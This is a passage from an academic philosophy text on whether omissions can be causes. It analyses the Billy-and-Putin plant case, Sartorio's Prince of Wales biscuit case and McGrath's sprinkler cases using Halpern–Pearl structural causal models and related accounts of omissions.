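Still, McGrath and Beebee hardly disagree about what people say. Beebee considers a definition on which an omission is a cause if the outcome depends on it and the omission is either abnormal or violates a moral, legal or other norm. She thinks this definition fits ordinary judgments as well as anyone could wish. She rejects it only as an account of what causation is, because she doesn't want causal facts to vary with whose standards one applies. McGrath allows that her proposal might describe only when people are willing to assert that an omission was a cause. Even then, those who think people are mistaken could use it to identify exactly which mistakes they have to explain.

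McGrath is unwilling to call some ordinary denials false just to keep norms out of the theory of causation, though she admits that doing so might seem worthwhile and that the choice between these readings may look like a fine point. Her reason is that philosophers have yet to produce a satisfactory account of causation without norms even for ordinary events. If omissions need norms, she would not be surprised to find them elsewhere in causation too.

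## When the missing action is a variable: Billy and Putin

The problem of Barry and Carlos entered the literature on structural models through a story in which the stranger is Vladimir Putin. Halpern and Pearl quote the story from a 2003 compendium by the philosophers Ned Hall and L. A. Paul, who credit it to McGrath. Suzy goes on holiday and leaves her favourite plant with Billy, who has promised to water it. He doesn't, and the plant dies, though it would have lived if he had watered it. But Putin didn't water the plant either, and it would also have lived if he had. Hall and Paul ask why we don't count Putin's omission as a cause too.

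Halpern and Pearl use the story to suggest that omissions may differ as causes from commissions (actions that somebody performs). However, their solution depends entirely on how the modeller treats the possibility that Putin waters the plant, not on any such difference.

### Why both omissions are causes

Halpern and Pearl don't write out the equations, but the obvious model has three endogenous variables:

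- B = 1 if Billy waters the plant, and B = 0 if not;
- P = 1 if Putin waters the plant, and P = 0 if not;
- D = 1 if the plant dies, and D = 0 if it survives.

A single watering is enough to save the plant, so

D = (1 − B) × (1 − P).

The exogenous variables determine what Billy and Putin do. In the story's context, neither waters the plant, so B = 0, P = 0 and D = 1.

Billy's omission, B = 0, is a cause of the plant's death, D = 1, under the 2005 version of the HP definition. AC1 holds because B = 0 and D = 1 are both true. For clause (a) of AC2, we leave the set H empty, so that there is no contingency, and set B to 1. P stays at 0, so D = (1 − 1) × (1 − 0) = 0 and the plant lives. Clause (b) then requires only that the plant still die when every variable keeps its actual value, which it does. AC3 holds because the only smaller part of a single fact is the empty set, and changing nothing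 doesn't save the plant.

For Putin, we set P to 1 instead. B stays at 0, so D = (1 − 0) × (1 − 1) = 0 and the plant again survives. The other steps are the same, so P = 0 is also a cause of D = 1. Both omissions are but-for causes, and Halpern proved that but-for causes are causes under all three versions of the definition, so the choice of version makes no difference here. The two omissions together are not a further cause, because AC3 rules out any combination if part of it meets the other conditions on its own.

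This is the same structure as the forest fire that needed both the lightning and the match. The plant's death needed both Billy and Putin to stay away, so Putin's staying away is related to the death as the match is to the fire. Swapping B and P throughout also leaves the equation and the actual values unchanged, so no definition that uses only equations and values can make Billy's omission a cause without making Putin's one too. Halpern (2008), in *Defaults and Normality in Causal Structures*, draws the same lesson from other pairs of stories with matching equations, and concludes that causation must involve something more than the equations.

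Adding people only makes things worse. Suppose n people could have watered the plant, with a variable Wᵢ for each. The equation becomes

D = (1 − W₁) × (1 − W₂) × … × (1 − Wₙ).

If nobody waters the plant, every factor is 1 and the plant dies. Setting any one variable to 1 makes the product 0, so each of the n omissions is a cause. A model with a variable for everyone alive would have about eight billion such causes.

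The same problem arises in Halpern and Pearl's hospital example. Billy is sick and needs medication on Monday, but his doctor forgets to give it to him, and he is still sick on Tuesday. The hospital has 99 other doctors, any of whom could have treated him. If the model has endogenous variables for what these doctors do, their omissions are also causes of his sickness on Tuesday. A modeller can leave those variables out, but Halpern points out that the modeller may need them to describe the patients the other doctors are supposed to treat.

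### Does Putin's omission count for less?

One might hope to accept all these causes but give most of them very little weight. Chockler and Halpern, in *Responsibility and Blame*, offer a measure that seems made for this. If X = x is a cause of an outcome, its degree of responsibility is

1 / (k + 1),

where k is the smallest number of other variables whose values we have to change before the outcome depends on X. If X = x is not a cause, the degree is 0.

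Their main example is an election with eleven voters. If the winner gets all eleven votes, no single vote matters until five other people switch sides, so each vote has a degree of responsibility of 1/6. If the result is 6–5, each of the six winning votes already matters and has a degree of responsibility of 1.

Putin's omission is like a vote in the 6–5 election. Nothing else has to change before the plant's survival depends on him, so k = 0 and his degree of responsibility is 1. Billy's is also 1, and so is everyone else's in the model with eight billion people. The degrees don't have to add up to 1, and adding bystanders doesn't lower them. If the plant needed waterings from ten different people and got none, nine others would have to act before any one person's watering mattered, so each omission would have a degree of 1/10. The degree measures how close the outcome came to depending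 on one person, regardless of whose job it was to water the plant.

Chockler and Halpern also define a degree of blame, which takes account of what a person knew. It is the person's average degree of responsibility across the situations they considered possible beforehand, weighted by how likely they thought each one was. In their example, ten marksmen shoot at a prisoner, and one has live bullets but nobody knows which. The marksman with live bullets has a degree of responsibility of 1 and the others have 0, but if each thinks any of the ten rifles is equally likely to have the live bullets, each has a degree of blame of 1/10. Similarly, if Billy was 90% sure that someone else would water the plant, his degree of blame for its death is 0.1.

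Degree of blame separates Billy from Putin, who presumably didn't know that the plant existed, but it does so by what they knew rather than by Billy's promise. If Putin had read about the plant and was certain that nobody else would water it, his degree of blame would be 1, yet most people would still find it absurd to say that he killed Suzy's plant. Chockler and Halpern don't claim to have captured moral responsibility, since they deliberately leave out intentions and the other actions open to a person. Blame also doesn't help with the original question, because Putin's omission is a cause in this model whatever he knew.

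### Three ways to exclude Putin

The simplest remedy is to drop P. The equation is then D = 1 − B, as in the model of the friend and the plant. The model can no longer express "P = 0", so AC1 can't be applied to that statement. The new equation is correct only if Putin stays away, but his absence is now part of the background, along with the lack of rain. Halpern and Pearl suspect that most people modelling the story would leave P out without thinking about it.

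A modeller could instead keep P but make it exogenous. The equation is again D = (1 − B) × (1 − P), but the context now sets P = 0. Putin's omission then can't count as a cause, because candidate causes must be values of endogenous variables. An intervention replaces a variable's equation, and P no longer has one. We can still compare a context where P = 0 with one where P = 1. With B at 0, the plant dies in the first and lives in the second. But HP causation is defined within a single context, so this comparison doesn't make Putin's omission a cause.

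The last option keeps P as an endogenous variable and restricts the possibilities. Halpern and Pearl add to the model a set of allowable settings, the combinations of values that the modeller admits when testing for causes. AC2 may use only these settings. Suppose the modeller removes every combination in which Putin waters the plant. Billy's omission is still a cause, because its witness, the setting where Billy waters the plant and Putin doesn't, is still allowable. For Putin's omission, clause (a) requires changing P from 0 to 1, its only other value. No allowable setting contains P = 1, so the clause fails and his omission isn't a cause.

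Halpern and Pearl also used allowable settings for another problem. A factory machine cuts off Fred's finger, a hospital sews it back on, and a month later it works perfectly. The accident obviously didn't cause the finger to work. But suppose the model includes Larry the loan shark, who might have been waiting outside to cut off the finger and throw it away, and who would have missed his chance if Fred had already gone to hospital. Larry wasn't there, but if he had been, Fred would have a working finger only because of the accident. The 2005 definition therefore makes the accident a cause. Halpern and Pearl disallow the settings where Larry is waiting if the idea is fanciful, and keep them if such attacks are common.

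The restriction has a more drastic effect on Putin's case than on Fred's because it removes the omitted action itself, so we cannot test whether Putin's omission was a cause. In Fred's case it removes only a contingency, and we can still ask what would have happened without the accident.

### Suzy's sister

Halpern and Pearl don't want to exclude everyone except Billy. They add Suzy's sister Maggie to the example, who has a key to the house and came by to check on things. Maggie wasn't responsible for the plant, but Suzy might reasonably be a little annoyed that Maggie didn't water it while she was there. They therefore think it reasonable to include the possibility that Maggie waters the plant.

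Let S = 1 if Maggie waters the plant. The equation is now

D = (1 − B) × (1 − P) × (1 − S),

and the modeller disallows P = 1 but not S = 1. Billy's and Maggie's omissions are then causes, and Putin's is not. Maggie never promised anything, so the line doesn't run between people who had a duty and people who didn't. Halpern and Pearl defend the exclusion of Putin on the ground that his watering the plant is "too ridiculous to consider", which nobody could say of Maggie. They leave it to the modeller to defend such choices, and whether ridiculousness is a good enough reason is a question about choosing models in general.

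Maggie's case also shows a weakness in the method. Suzy is slightly annoyed with Maggie and presumably much more annoyed with Billy, but a setting is either allowable or not. Once Maggie's watering is allowable, her omission is as much a cause as Billy's, with the same degree of responsibility.

A fixed set of allowable settings has a second weakness, which Halpern explains with the hundred doctors. Suppose doctor 1 is in charge of Billy and forgets to treat him. Doctor 7 isn't in charge, so doctor 7's omission shouldn't count as a cause. If we disallow every setting where doctor 7 is in charge of Billy and treats him, the model also can't count the omission as a cause on a day when doctor 7 really is in charge and forgets. If we allow those settings, the 2005 definition makes doctor 7's omission a cause even when doctor 1 is in charge, because Billy's recovery depends on whether doctor 7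 treats him under the contingency that doctor 7 is in charge. Halpern concludes that what counts as reasonable has to vary with the context, and replaces the fixed set with a ranking of possibilities by how normal they are.

The 2015 definition allows another solution. Under this definition, the test can't change which doctor is in charge, because other variables can only be held at their actual values. If another doctor is in charge, testing doctor 7's omission therefore requires a combination in which doctor 7 treats Billy without being in charge of him. A modeller can disallow all such combinations once and for all, provided the test applies to the complete combination and not just to the variable we changed. Doctor 7's omission is then a cause on days when doctor 7 is in charge and not on other days.

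This works only because the model has variables for who is in charge. The corresponding variables for the plant would record who promised to water it, and the modeller would disallow waterings by people who hadn't promised. That would exclude Putin, and would correctly include him if he did promise. But it would also exclude Maggie, and it would bring promises back into the theory of causation, much as McGrath proposed.

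### What an omission needs in order to be a cause

All these results depend on a condition that follows from the definition. Let X = x be an omission, where x means that no event of a certain type occurs.

AC1 requires X = x to be true in the model, and the definition covers only statements about endogenous variables. So X must be endogenous.

AC2 then changes X to a value x′, which must differ from x. If the two were the same, clause (a) of the 2005 definition would require the outcome not to occur under certain settings, while clause (b) would require it to occur under those same settings. In the 2015 definition, nothing would have changed, so the outcome would still occur. Since x means that no event of the type occurs, any other value must mean that one does. The range of X must therefore include the omitted action.

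Finally, clause (a) requires the outcome to disappear when X takes the value x′, and the settings that show this must be allowable. Putting the steps together, an omission can be a cause of an outcome in a structural model only if:

1. the omission is a value of an endogenous variable;
2. the range of that variable includes the omitted action;
3. in some allowable setting where the action occurs, the outcome does not.

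Dropping P or making it exogenous violates the first requirement. Disallowing Putin's watering leaves the first two in place and violates the third.

An omission needs a variable, but having one isn't enough. Suppose Billy also failed to sing to the plant, and we add a variable for singing. The equation for D doesn't contain that variable, so singing makes no difference to whether the plant dies, whatever values we give B and P. His not singing therefore isn't a cause of the death, even though it has a variable and an alternative.

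This derivation also applies to actions. If x stands for an action, the range of X must include an alternative, such as not acting, and the outcome must be absent in some allowable setting with that alternative. Halpern gives the example of a forest fire model with variables only for lightning and a dropped match. An unattended campfire can't be a cause in that model, although it can burn down a forest just as a dropped match can.

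Sometimes an omission meets the condition and a commission in the same story doesn't. Hall has another version of the hospital case, in which one dose of the medicine is harmless but two are lethal. Monday's doctor treats Billy, so Tuesday's doctor, who would otherwise have treated him, doesn't. Billy is alive on Wednesday. Tuesday's omission is a cause of his being alive, because a second dose would have killed him. Monday's treatment is not a cause, because without it he would have had at most one dose, and he survives in every setting with fewer than two.

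Halpern and Pearl observe that the same equations fit a story in which 0 stands for giving Tuesday's treatment and 1 for withholding it. In that story, Billy starts a course of medicine on Monday that kills him if he stops. Giving the treatment on Tuesday then has the causal role that omitting it has in Hall's story.

### Not a cause, or not a question?

Halpern and Pearl write that we could get the same result about Putin either by disallowing his watering or by not making it an endogenous variable. The results are the same for Billy, but not for Putin.

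| How the model treats P | Would the plant have lived if Putin had watered it? | Was his omission a cause of its death? |
|---|---|---|
| Endogenous, all settings allowable | Yes | Yes |
| Endogenous, his watering disallowed | Yes | No |
| Exogenous | Yes, if we compare contexts | Not a question the definition covers |
| No variable | The model can't express this | The model can't express this |

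The answer is "no" only if the model disallows Putin's watering. Without an endogenous variable for P, there is no candidate cause to test. Halpern describes the choice of variables as fixing the "language" of the discussion, since we can't add new events as we go along. In his example, Sam has lung cancer and the model has no variable for smoking. We can't conclude from this model that smoking caused Sam's cancer, but the model isn't evidence that it didn't.

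If we say that whatever a model leaves out is not a cause in that model, those verdicts reflect the modeller's interests rather than facts about cancer or plants. Halpern and Pearl sometimes write as if they had adopted this convention, for instance when they explain that the other 99 doctors' omissions aren't causes because the model has no variables for them. By the same convention, smoking isn't a cause of Sam's cancer in Halpern's model, which has no variable for smoking.

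The difference matters to McGrath's dilemma because one of the claims she wants to keep is that the stranger's omission was not a cause. A model without a variable for the stranger neither supports nor contradicts this claim, so it is compatible even with a model in which everyone's omission is a cause. The equation D = 1 − B has no variable for Putin, so it can't settle an argument between Suzy and a philosopher about whether his omission was a cause.

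Disallowing Putin's watering produces McGrath's claim and fits people's other judgments. As the table shows, the plant would still have lived in this model if he had watered it, because the equation for D hasn't changed. Alice makes both judgments, a combination that was a problem for Lewis. However, but-for causes are no longer always causes. Halpern's proof that all three versions accept them assumes that we may use any setting, and here the modeller has removed the one we need. The model reproduces Alice's judgment only because the modeller decided in advance not to consider the possibility that would have contradicted it.

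### Causes that are not values of variables

All of this might seem to be a side effect of requiring causes to be values of variables. *Causality Without Causal Models*, by Halpern and Pass, drops that requirement. They allow a cause to be any statement in a suitable language, including a negation, a disjunction or a statement about what somebody believes. Roughly, A is a cause of B if:

- A and B are both true;
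- there is some true statement C such that, if A had been false and C still true, B would have been false;
- no weaker statement than A would do in its place.

C serves the same purpose as freezing variables in the 2015 definition, and it must come from a set of statements that we choose in advance.

Let A be the statement that Putin doesn't water the plant. Halpern and Pass prove that the new definition agrees with the 2015 HP definition about every cause the older one can express, provided we apply the new definition to a structural model and only allow C to be a conjunction of statements giving variables their values. The condition for omissions is then unchanged.

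The new definition also applies to Lewis's models of possible worlds (Halpern and Pass call the worlds "states"). In these models, "if A had been false, B would have been false" is true if B is false in all the closest states where A is false. An omission doesn't need its own variable, but the language must still be able to express it. If no statement in the language is about Putin and the plant, his omission can't be a cause, for the same reason as in the model without P.

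The requirement that the omitted action be possible works less well. Suppose we try to exclude Putin by leaving out every state where he waters the plant. Then A is false in no state, and Halpern and Pass follow the usual rule that a counterfactual is trivially true when no state satisfies its "if" clause. It is therefore trivially true that the plant would have lived if Putin had watered it. His omission passes the main test for causing the plant's death, or any other fact, such as the height of Mount Everest. In a structural model, by contrast, removing the alternative stops an omission from being a cause. Halpern and Pass's theorem about agreement with the HP definition for Lewis's models avoids the problem because it covers only models with a state for every combination of values. Anyone who uses the definition more widely should add an explicit requirement that the omitted action occurs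 in some state.

We also have to restrict which statements can serve as C. Suppose Putin wore a blue tie that week, and let C be "Putin wore a blue tie or the plant didn't die". C is true because he wore the tie. If he hadn't worn a blue tie and C had still been true, the plant wouldn't have died, so the tie passes the test for causing its death. Halpern and Pass point out that arbitrary disjunctions would make the definition trivial in this way, and they allow only very limited ones. The choice of permitted statements determines what we can hold fixed, just as the choice of variables does in the HP definition, and it needs as much justification.

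The HP definition and the new one also differ in which alternatives to the omission matter. Halpern and Pass imagine Bob in a room with a ticking bomb, which he can defuse by entering a secret 100-digit code. He runs away and the bomb explodes. Under the HP definition, his running away is a cause because he could have entered the right code instead. Under the new definition, if C may not contain disjunctions, the answer depends on what Bob would have entered in the closest states where he stays. Running away is then a cause if he knows the code, but not if he would have typed the wrong digits. Halpern and Pass think this answer is more reasonable for a long code, but they prefer the HP verdict for a one-digit code that Bob could find by trying each digit.

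Putin's case has no such complication, since any ordinary watering would have saved the plant. That he was so unlikely to water it doesn't keep his omission from counting as a cause. Under the definition, what matters is whether the plant is alive in the closest states where he waters it, however far away those are, and it is alive in all of them.

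## What the alternative to a failure to act is

To model Putin's failure to water the plant, we need only a variable for whether he waters it. But a person who isn't watering a plant is always doing something else. Suppose a gardener paints a fence when he should be watering. A modeller can give him a variable that contrasts watering with not watering, or one that lists the things he might have done. The choice can change what counts as a cause, because under the HP definition we test a candidate cause by replacing its actual value with another value from the same variable's range.

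With the two-valued variable W, the gardener's omission is W = 0, the equation is D = 1 − W, and the omission causes the death as before. We can replace W with a variable X that has three values: water, paint and sleep. The plant dies unless X = water. The gardener paints the fence, so X = paint and D = 1. Changing X to water saves the plant, so in this model painting the fence is a cause of the plant's death under every version of the definition.

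The omission itself can't be a cause in this model. The HP definition accepts only values of variables, or conjunctions of them, as causes, and "The gardener doesn't water the plant" isn't a value of X, since it is true both when X = paint and when X = sleep. The minimality condition AC3 doesn't help, because it removes surplus conjuncts, such as the sneeze that accompanied the dropped cigarette, but not surplus detail within a single value.

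Suppose also that if the gardener hadn't painted the fence, he would have slept. Then the plant would have died even if he hadn't painted. X = paint still counts as a cause, because the definition lets us change X to any other value in its range, however unlikely. If the modeller takes "water" out of the range and leaves only "paint" and "sleep", nothing the gardener does is a cause of the death.

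A two-valued variable can also hide detail about the action that wasn't taken. W = 1 doesn't specify how much water the plant gets. If one litre would save it and twenty would drown it, D = 1 − W is correct only if the gardener would have used a sensible amount. With a variable for litres, his omission is a cause as long as some amount in the variable's range would have saved the plant.

### The Prince of Wales and the biscuit

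In 2010, Carolina Sartorio raised a problem that depends on what a person does instead of watering a plant. Weslake adapts it in *Proportionality, Contrast and Explanation*. The Prince of Wales has promised to water the Queen's plant while she is away. He eats a biscuit instead, the plant dies, and he gets a stomach ache. If he hadn't eaten the biscuit, he would have watered the plant and felt fine.

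Sartorio judges that the Prince's failure to water the plant caused its death and that his eating the biscuit didn't. Yet the death depends on the eating, since without the biscuit he would have watered the plant. Sartorio calls the eating an unwanted positive cause. The case also has an unwanted negative cause. If the Prince had watered the plant, he wouldn't have had a stomach ache, but nobody would blame the ache on his failure to water it.

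Structural models can represent this story in at least three ways. Let E = 1 if the Prince eats the biscuit, W = 1 if he waters the plant, D = 1 if it dies, and S = 1 if he gets a stomach ache.

The simplest model has one variable, X, for everything he might do. If its only values are "eat" and "water", eating and failing to water share a value. That value causes both the death and the stomach ache, so the model can't separate Sartorio's claims. Adding a third value, "go to the theatre", distinguishes eating from not watering, but then X = eat causes the death and the omission has no value of its own, as with the fence.

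A second model has separate variables and makes the watering depend on the eating:

W = 1 − E, D = 1 − W, S = E.

In the story, E = 1, W = 0, D = 1 and S = 1. Setting E to 0 makes W = 1 and D = 0, so eating the biscuit is a but-for cause of the plant's death. The failure to water also causes the death, but it doesn't cause the stomach ache, because setting W to 1 leaves E at 1. This model therefore removes the unwanted negative cause but keeps the unwanted positive one. Suppose we reverse the dependence and write E = 1 − W, perhaps because the Prince eats only to fill the time he saves by not watering. Then eating the biscuit no longer causes the death, but the failure to water causes the stomach ache.

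In a third model, exogenous variables determine E and W separately, with D = 1 − W and S = E as before. Setting E to 0 now leaves W at 0, so the plant still dies. The omission causes only the death, and the biscuit causes only the stomach ache.

| Model of the Prince | Did eating cause the death? | Did not watering cause the death? | Did not watering cause the stomach ache? |
|---|---|---|---|
| One variable: eat or water | Yes | Same value as eating | Same value as eating |
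| Watering depends on eating | Yes | Yes | No |
| Eating depends on watering | No | Yes | Yes |
| Eating and watering independent | No | Yes | No |

Only the model with independent variables agrees with all of Sartorio's judgments, but it seems to contradict the story, in which the Prince would have watered the plant if he hadn't eaten the biscuit. Maslen (2020), in *Causation, absences, and the Prince of Wales*, defends the counterfactual approach by looking for a common cause of the eating and the failure to water. The obvious candidate is the Prince's decision to eat instead of watering. Let C = 1 if he makes that decision, so that E = C and W = 1 − C. An intervention that sets E to 0 leaves C at 1, so he still doesn't water the plant and it still dies. "If he hadn't eaten, he would have watered" is then true only if we backtrack and suppose that he had decided differently. The decision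 causes both the death and the stomach ache, which seems right.

A reviewer gave Maslen a harder case. The Prince can't eat biscuits on Earth while walking on the Moon, so his stomach ache seems to depend on his not walking on the Moon, and no decision explains both his eating the biscuits and his not walking on the Moon. Maslen answers that both were caused by the Prince not being on the Moon shortly beforehand. This is a little contrived, but it works in a model because holding his earlier location fixed rules out the moonwalk.

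Whether the watering should depend on the eating is partly a matter of what the Prince would do if he couldn't eat the biscuits. Suppose a footman takes the tin away before he can eat one. If the Prince has already decided not to water the plant, it will still die, and the common-cause model is correct. But if he would water the plant instead, W depends on E, and eating the biscuit is a cause of the death on any version of the HP definition. This seems less absurd than Sartorio's judgment suggests. If the biscuit had contained a sedative and the Prince had slept all afternoon, most people would say that it led to the plant's death. So the other activity becomes a cause of the death in two situations, when it shares a variable with the watering and when the equation for the watering contains it.

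A further difficulty arises if the two activities exclude each other. The Prince can water the plant while eating a biscuit, but not while asleep. Let E = 1 now mean that he sleeps, and suppose that the modeller disallows any setting in which he both sleeps and waters the plant. Under the 2015 definition, testing whether W = 0 is a cause requires that setting, because E has to stay at 1. If the watering depends on the sleeping, sleeping is a cause of the death and the failure to water isn't, which is the reverse of what Sartorio wanted. If the variables are independent, the cause is sleeping and not watering together, and each is only part of it. The 2005 definition avoids this result because it lets us set E to 0 while testing W. The problem arises from using two variables for one choice, and a modeller who does so must be willing to consider the Prince doing both things at once.

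### Too much detail or too little

Even in the fence model, one might think that the painting is the wrong thing to mention. All that mattered for the plant was that the gardener wasn't watering it. The philosopher Stephen Yablo made this idea precise by requiring causes to be proportional to their effects, with neither too much detail nor too little.

Tiehen, in *The Role Functionalist Theory of Absences*, illustrates the requirement with two pigeons. Sophie has learned to peck at anything red, and Emma pecks only at scarlet. Both see a scarlet triangle and peck. Sophie would also have pecked at crimson, so the cause of her pecking is that the triangle was red. Emma wouldn't have, so the cause of hers is that it was scarlet. The gardener's case is like Sophie's. If he had failed to water the plant while doing something other than napping, such as watching the news, it would still have died,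 so the cause of its death is the failure and not the nap. The Prince's stomach ache is more like Emma's case. If he had failed to water the plant but hadn't eaten the biscuit, he might well have felt fine, so the cause of the stomach ache is eating the biscuit.

Sartorio doesn't think this solves the problem. In another version of the story, if the Prince hadn't eaten the biscuit, he would have gone for a walk in the cold and got a stomach ache anyway. Going to the theatre or watering the plant would have prevented the stomach ache. Under Yablo's test, we consider what would have happened if he had failed to water the plant without eating the biscuit. He would have gone for the walk and still had the stomach ache, so by this test his failure to water the plant is a cause of it.

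Weslake replies that it is enough if the Prince had some relevant alternative, such as the theatre, that would have spared him the stomach ache, even if he would have done something else instead. The HP definition is much the same, since it lets us use any value in the variable's range. Let X have the values eat, walk, theatre and water, with a stomach ache if he eats or walks. X = eat is then a cause of the stomach ache, because X = theatre would have prevented it. If the range contained only "eat" and "walk", X = eat wouldn't be a cause. Changing the range is enough to change the verdict here, since the Prince eats in both models and their equations agree about eating and walking.

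But Weslake finds a new problem with proportionality. "Eating or walking" is less specific than "eating", and it is also sufficient for a stomach ache. Similarly, nobody's watering the plant is less specific than the Prince's not watering it, and is sufficient for its death. For any effect, the disjunction of everything that would have been sufficient for it will count as more proportional than any ordinary cause. Weslake calls this problem cheap sufficiency and lists several ways to exclude such disjunctions, but none is easy to apply to omissions. For example, it is unclear what would make one omission more natural than another.

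A structural model avoids this problem because its candidate causes are the values that the modeller has chosen. Proportionality can still guide that choice. A single value can stand for many activities if they all have the same effect on the outcome. Painting, sleeping and watching the news all leave the plant dry, so W = 0 can stand for all of them in an equation for D. It can't do so in an equation for the Prince's stomach ache, because eating the biscuit gives him one and going to the theatre doesn't. Writing S = 1 − W lumps those activities together and leads to the wrong conclusion that the failure to water caused the stomach ache. Even for the plant, the lumping is only approximate. Tiehen points out that the gardener might have failed to water the plant because he was busy giving it a wonder drug that let it live without water.

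Weslake also considers putting the alternative into the causal claim itself. On a contrastive theory, a cause is always one thing rather than another. In the version with the cold walk, eating rather than going to the theatre caused the stomach ache, but eating rather than walking didn't. A model with one variable, X, for everything the Prince might do gives these results if we report which value we changed X to. It also implies that eating the biscuit rather than watering the plant caused the plant to die, which sounds much better than saying that the biscuit killed it.

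Weslake accepts contrastive claims like these but doubts that they explain ordinary judgments. The philosopher Jonathan Schaffer interprets "the Prince's failure to water the plant caused his stomach ache" as the claim that the Prince's eating the biscuit rather than watering the plant caused his stomach ache. That claim is true, but people judge the original sentence false. Weslake's own solution is that Sartorio's unwanted causes are genuine causes, and that people avoid mentioning them because better explanations are available. McGrath's complaint about Lewis could also be made against this solution, since the Queen would deny that the biscuit killed her plant, not just decline to mention it.

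### What an omission is

These choices reflect a disagreement about what an omission is. On one view, it is whatever the person was actually doing. Bernstein describes Schaffer's version, in which the gardener's failure to water the plant is his painting of the fence "described negatively". Jonathan Payton also identifies omissions with ordinary events, as does Montminy (2020) in *Omissions and Their Effects*, where "Ali's non-jogging" refers to whatever Ali is doing at the time. This identity view is attractive because it makes omissions no more mysterious than painting or napping. In a structural model, it suggests a single variable for the gardener's activity, with the omission as its actual value.

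David Lewis objected that the gardener's nap and his failure to water the plant don't have the same effects. If the gardener hadn't been napping, he might have watched the news, and the plant would have died anyway. So its death depends on his not watering it, but not on his nap. Montminy answers that the two differ in what it is appropriate to say about them, not in what they cause. Defenders of the identity view can give a different answer using the HP definition. In a model with a single variable for the gardener's activity, the nap is a cause of the death because watering is one of the variable's possible values, whether or not he would have watered the plant if he hadn't napped. But anyone who gives this answer has to accept that the nap killed the plant.

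Timing is also a problem for the identity view. Bernstein, in *Omissions as Possibilities*, imagines an airline technician who should perform a half-hour safety check at some point between one and three o'clock. He snacks instead, and the plane crashes. He could have started the check at one o'clock, or at 1:47, so no particular half-hour of snacking seems to be the omission. If the omission were everything that happened in those two hours, it would include most of the world. The view also makes one activity identical to a great many omissions. Bernstein's typing would be both a failure to score a football goal and a failure to cook a nine-course meal, so these failures would be identical to each other, though they would presumably have different effects. A modeller can give each omitted action its own two-valued variable, but then the variables, rather than the typing, distinguish the omissions.

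Bernstein holds that an omission has three parts: an actual event, a possible event, and a relation that makes the possible event a way the actual one could have gone. The technician's omission consists of his snack, the safety check he performs in some other possible world, and the fact that his snack could have been a safety check. This closely matches the structure of a variable. The snack is the actual value, the check is an alternative value, and putting them in one range treats them as ways the same stretch of time could have gone. On this view, the alternative is an essential part of the omission, not something we add later to test for causation.

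Bernstein also requires the possible event to be close to actuality. Very little would have to change for the technician to perform the check, but much more would have to change for Barack Obama to do it, and Abraham Lincoln would have to be brought back to life. Bernstein classes Obama's and Lincoln's not checking as mere absences, so she uses "omission" more narrowly here than McGrath does. This suggests that a modeller should leave remote actions out of the variable's range. But closeness comes in degrees, and a range either contains a value or doesn't. Bernstein admits that there is no sharp cutoff for an aviation hobbyist who happens to be near the plane and would know how to check it. She also denies that possible events cause actual ones, and says only that omissions are "causally salient". Her account therefore fits the variable better than it fits the HP definition, which counts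 the variable's value as a cause.

Tiehen defines omissions by their causal role. Functionalists about the mind hold that being in pain is having some state that plays a certain causal role, and that different states may play it in humans and in Martians. Tiehen proposes that failing to water a plant is likewise being in some condition that plays the role of a failure to water, such as causing the plant to die. Napping or watching the news can fill this role. The nap realises the omission, as a particular brain state might realise pain, but isn't identical to it.

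This account favours the two-valued variable. W = 0 is true whenever the gardener does any of the things that realise the omission, and it doesn't record which. But it wouldn't be safe to put W in the same model as a detailed activity variable X, because counterfactual tests of causation are supposed to compare distinct things. When X = nap, the nap itself makes W = 0 true rather than causing it later, and no intervention could set W to 1 while the gardener went on napping.

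Tiehen's theory has two drawbacks. It makes omissions disjunctive events (napping or watching the news or writing a novel, and so on), and Lewis denied that such events exist. It also requires that properties have their causal powers necessarily. Otherwise there could be a world where watering killed plants just as drought does here, and Tiehen's definition would imply that people watering plants there were failing to water them. But a modeller can use the two-valued variable without accepting either commitment. The variable requires only that no watering occurred and that every realistic way of not watering has the same effect on the plant. This is the variable to use if we want the omission, and not the fence, to be the cause.

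### When acting might not have helped

In the examples so far, watering would always have been enough to save the plant. McGrath gives two cases in which it might not have been. She doesn't use structural models, so the verdicts that follow are calculated from the HP definitions and are not hers.

In one case, Bertha would have poured acid on the plant if Barry had watered it. Barry's failure to water the plant is a cause because we can hold the acid at its actual value, unpoured, while supposing that he waters it.

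McGrath devised the other case to avoid any doubt about whether the plant would have died the same death. Alice asks Barry to turn on the sprinkler system, and he doesn't. If he had, the system would have malfunctioned before any water reached the plant. The death would clearly have been the same, but McGrath finds it less clear that Barry's omission caused it.

Her description leaves open what kind of malfunction this is. Suppose first that the sprinkler has a standing defect, such as a cracked pipe. Let B = 1 if Barry turns it on, and let F = 1 if the pipe is cracked, whatever Barry does. The equation is

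D = max(1 − B, F),

with B = 0, F = 1 and D = 1. Setting B to 1 doesn't save the plant. Under the 2015 definition, the only other thing we can do is hold F at its actual value of 1, and that doesn't help. So Barry's omission isn't a cause by itself. Changing both values, to B = 1 and F = 0, does save the plant, so the omission and the crack together are a cause and each is part of it. The 2005 definition makes the omission a cause in its own right, because it lets us repair the pipe while testing what Barry does. If F is exogenous, neither definition makes his omission a cause or part of one.

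Now suppose that the sprinkler malfunctions only when somebody switches it on. Let M = 1 if the malfunction occurs. The equations are

M = B and D = max(1 − B, M),

with B = 0, M = 0 and D = 1. These equations have the same form as those for Bertha's acid, with the malfunction in place of the acid. Since Barry never touches the switch, no malfunction occurs, and we can hold M at 0. Setting B to 1 then saves the plant. The 2015 definition therefore makes Barry's omission a cause by itself, although it was only part of a cause with the cracked pipe.

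It is hard to believe that so much depends on the kind of malfunction, and in fact the difference comes from the choice of variables. Even a cracked pipe does nothing until water runs through it. So add a variable L to the model with the standing defect, where L = 1 if the water leaks away:

L = B × F and D = max(1 − B, L).

The plant's fate is the same as before for every combination of B and F. But L's actual value is 0, because nobody turned the sprinkler on. Holding L at 0 and setting B to 1 saves the plant, so Barry's omission is now a cause by itself and the crack isn't part of one. Adding a detail that everyone would accept has changed what counts as a cause.

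A modeller can block this result by disallowing the setting that produces it, in which Barry turns on a sprinkler with a cracked pipe and no water leaks. The omission and the crack are then joint causes again. The modeller can't justify a similar restriction in Bertha's case, because Barry could water the plant while Bertha, for once, leaves the acid in the cupboard. This may be why McGrath found the acid case clearer, even though a malfunction at the switch has the same equations.

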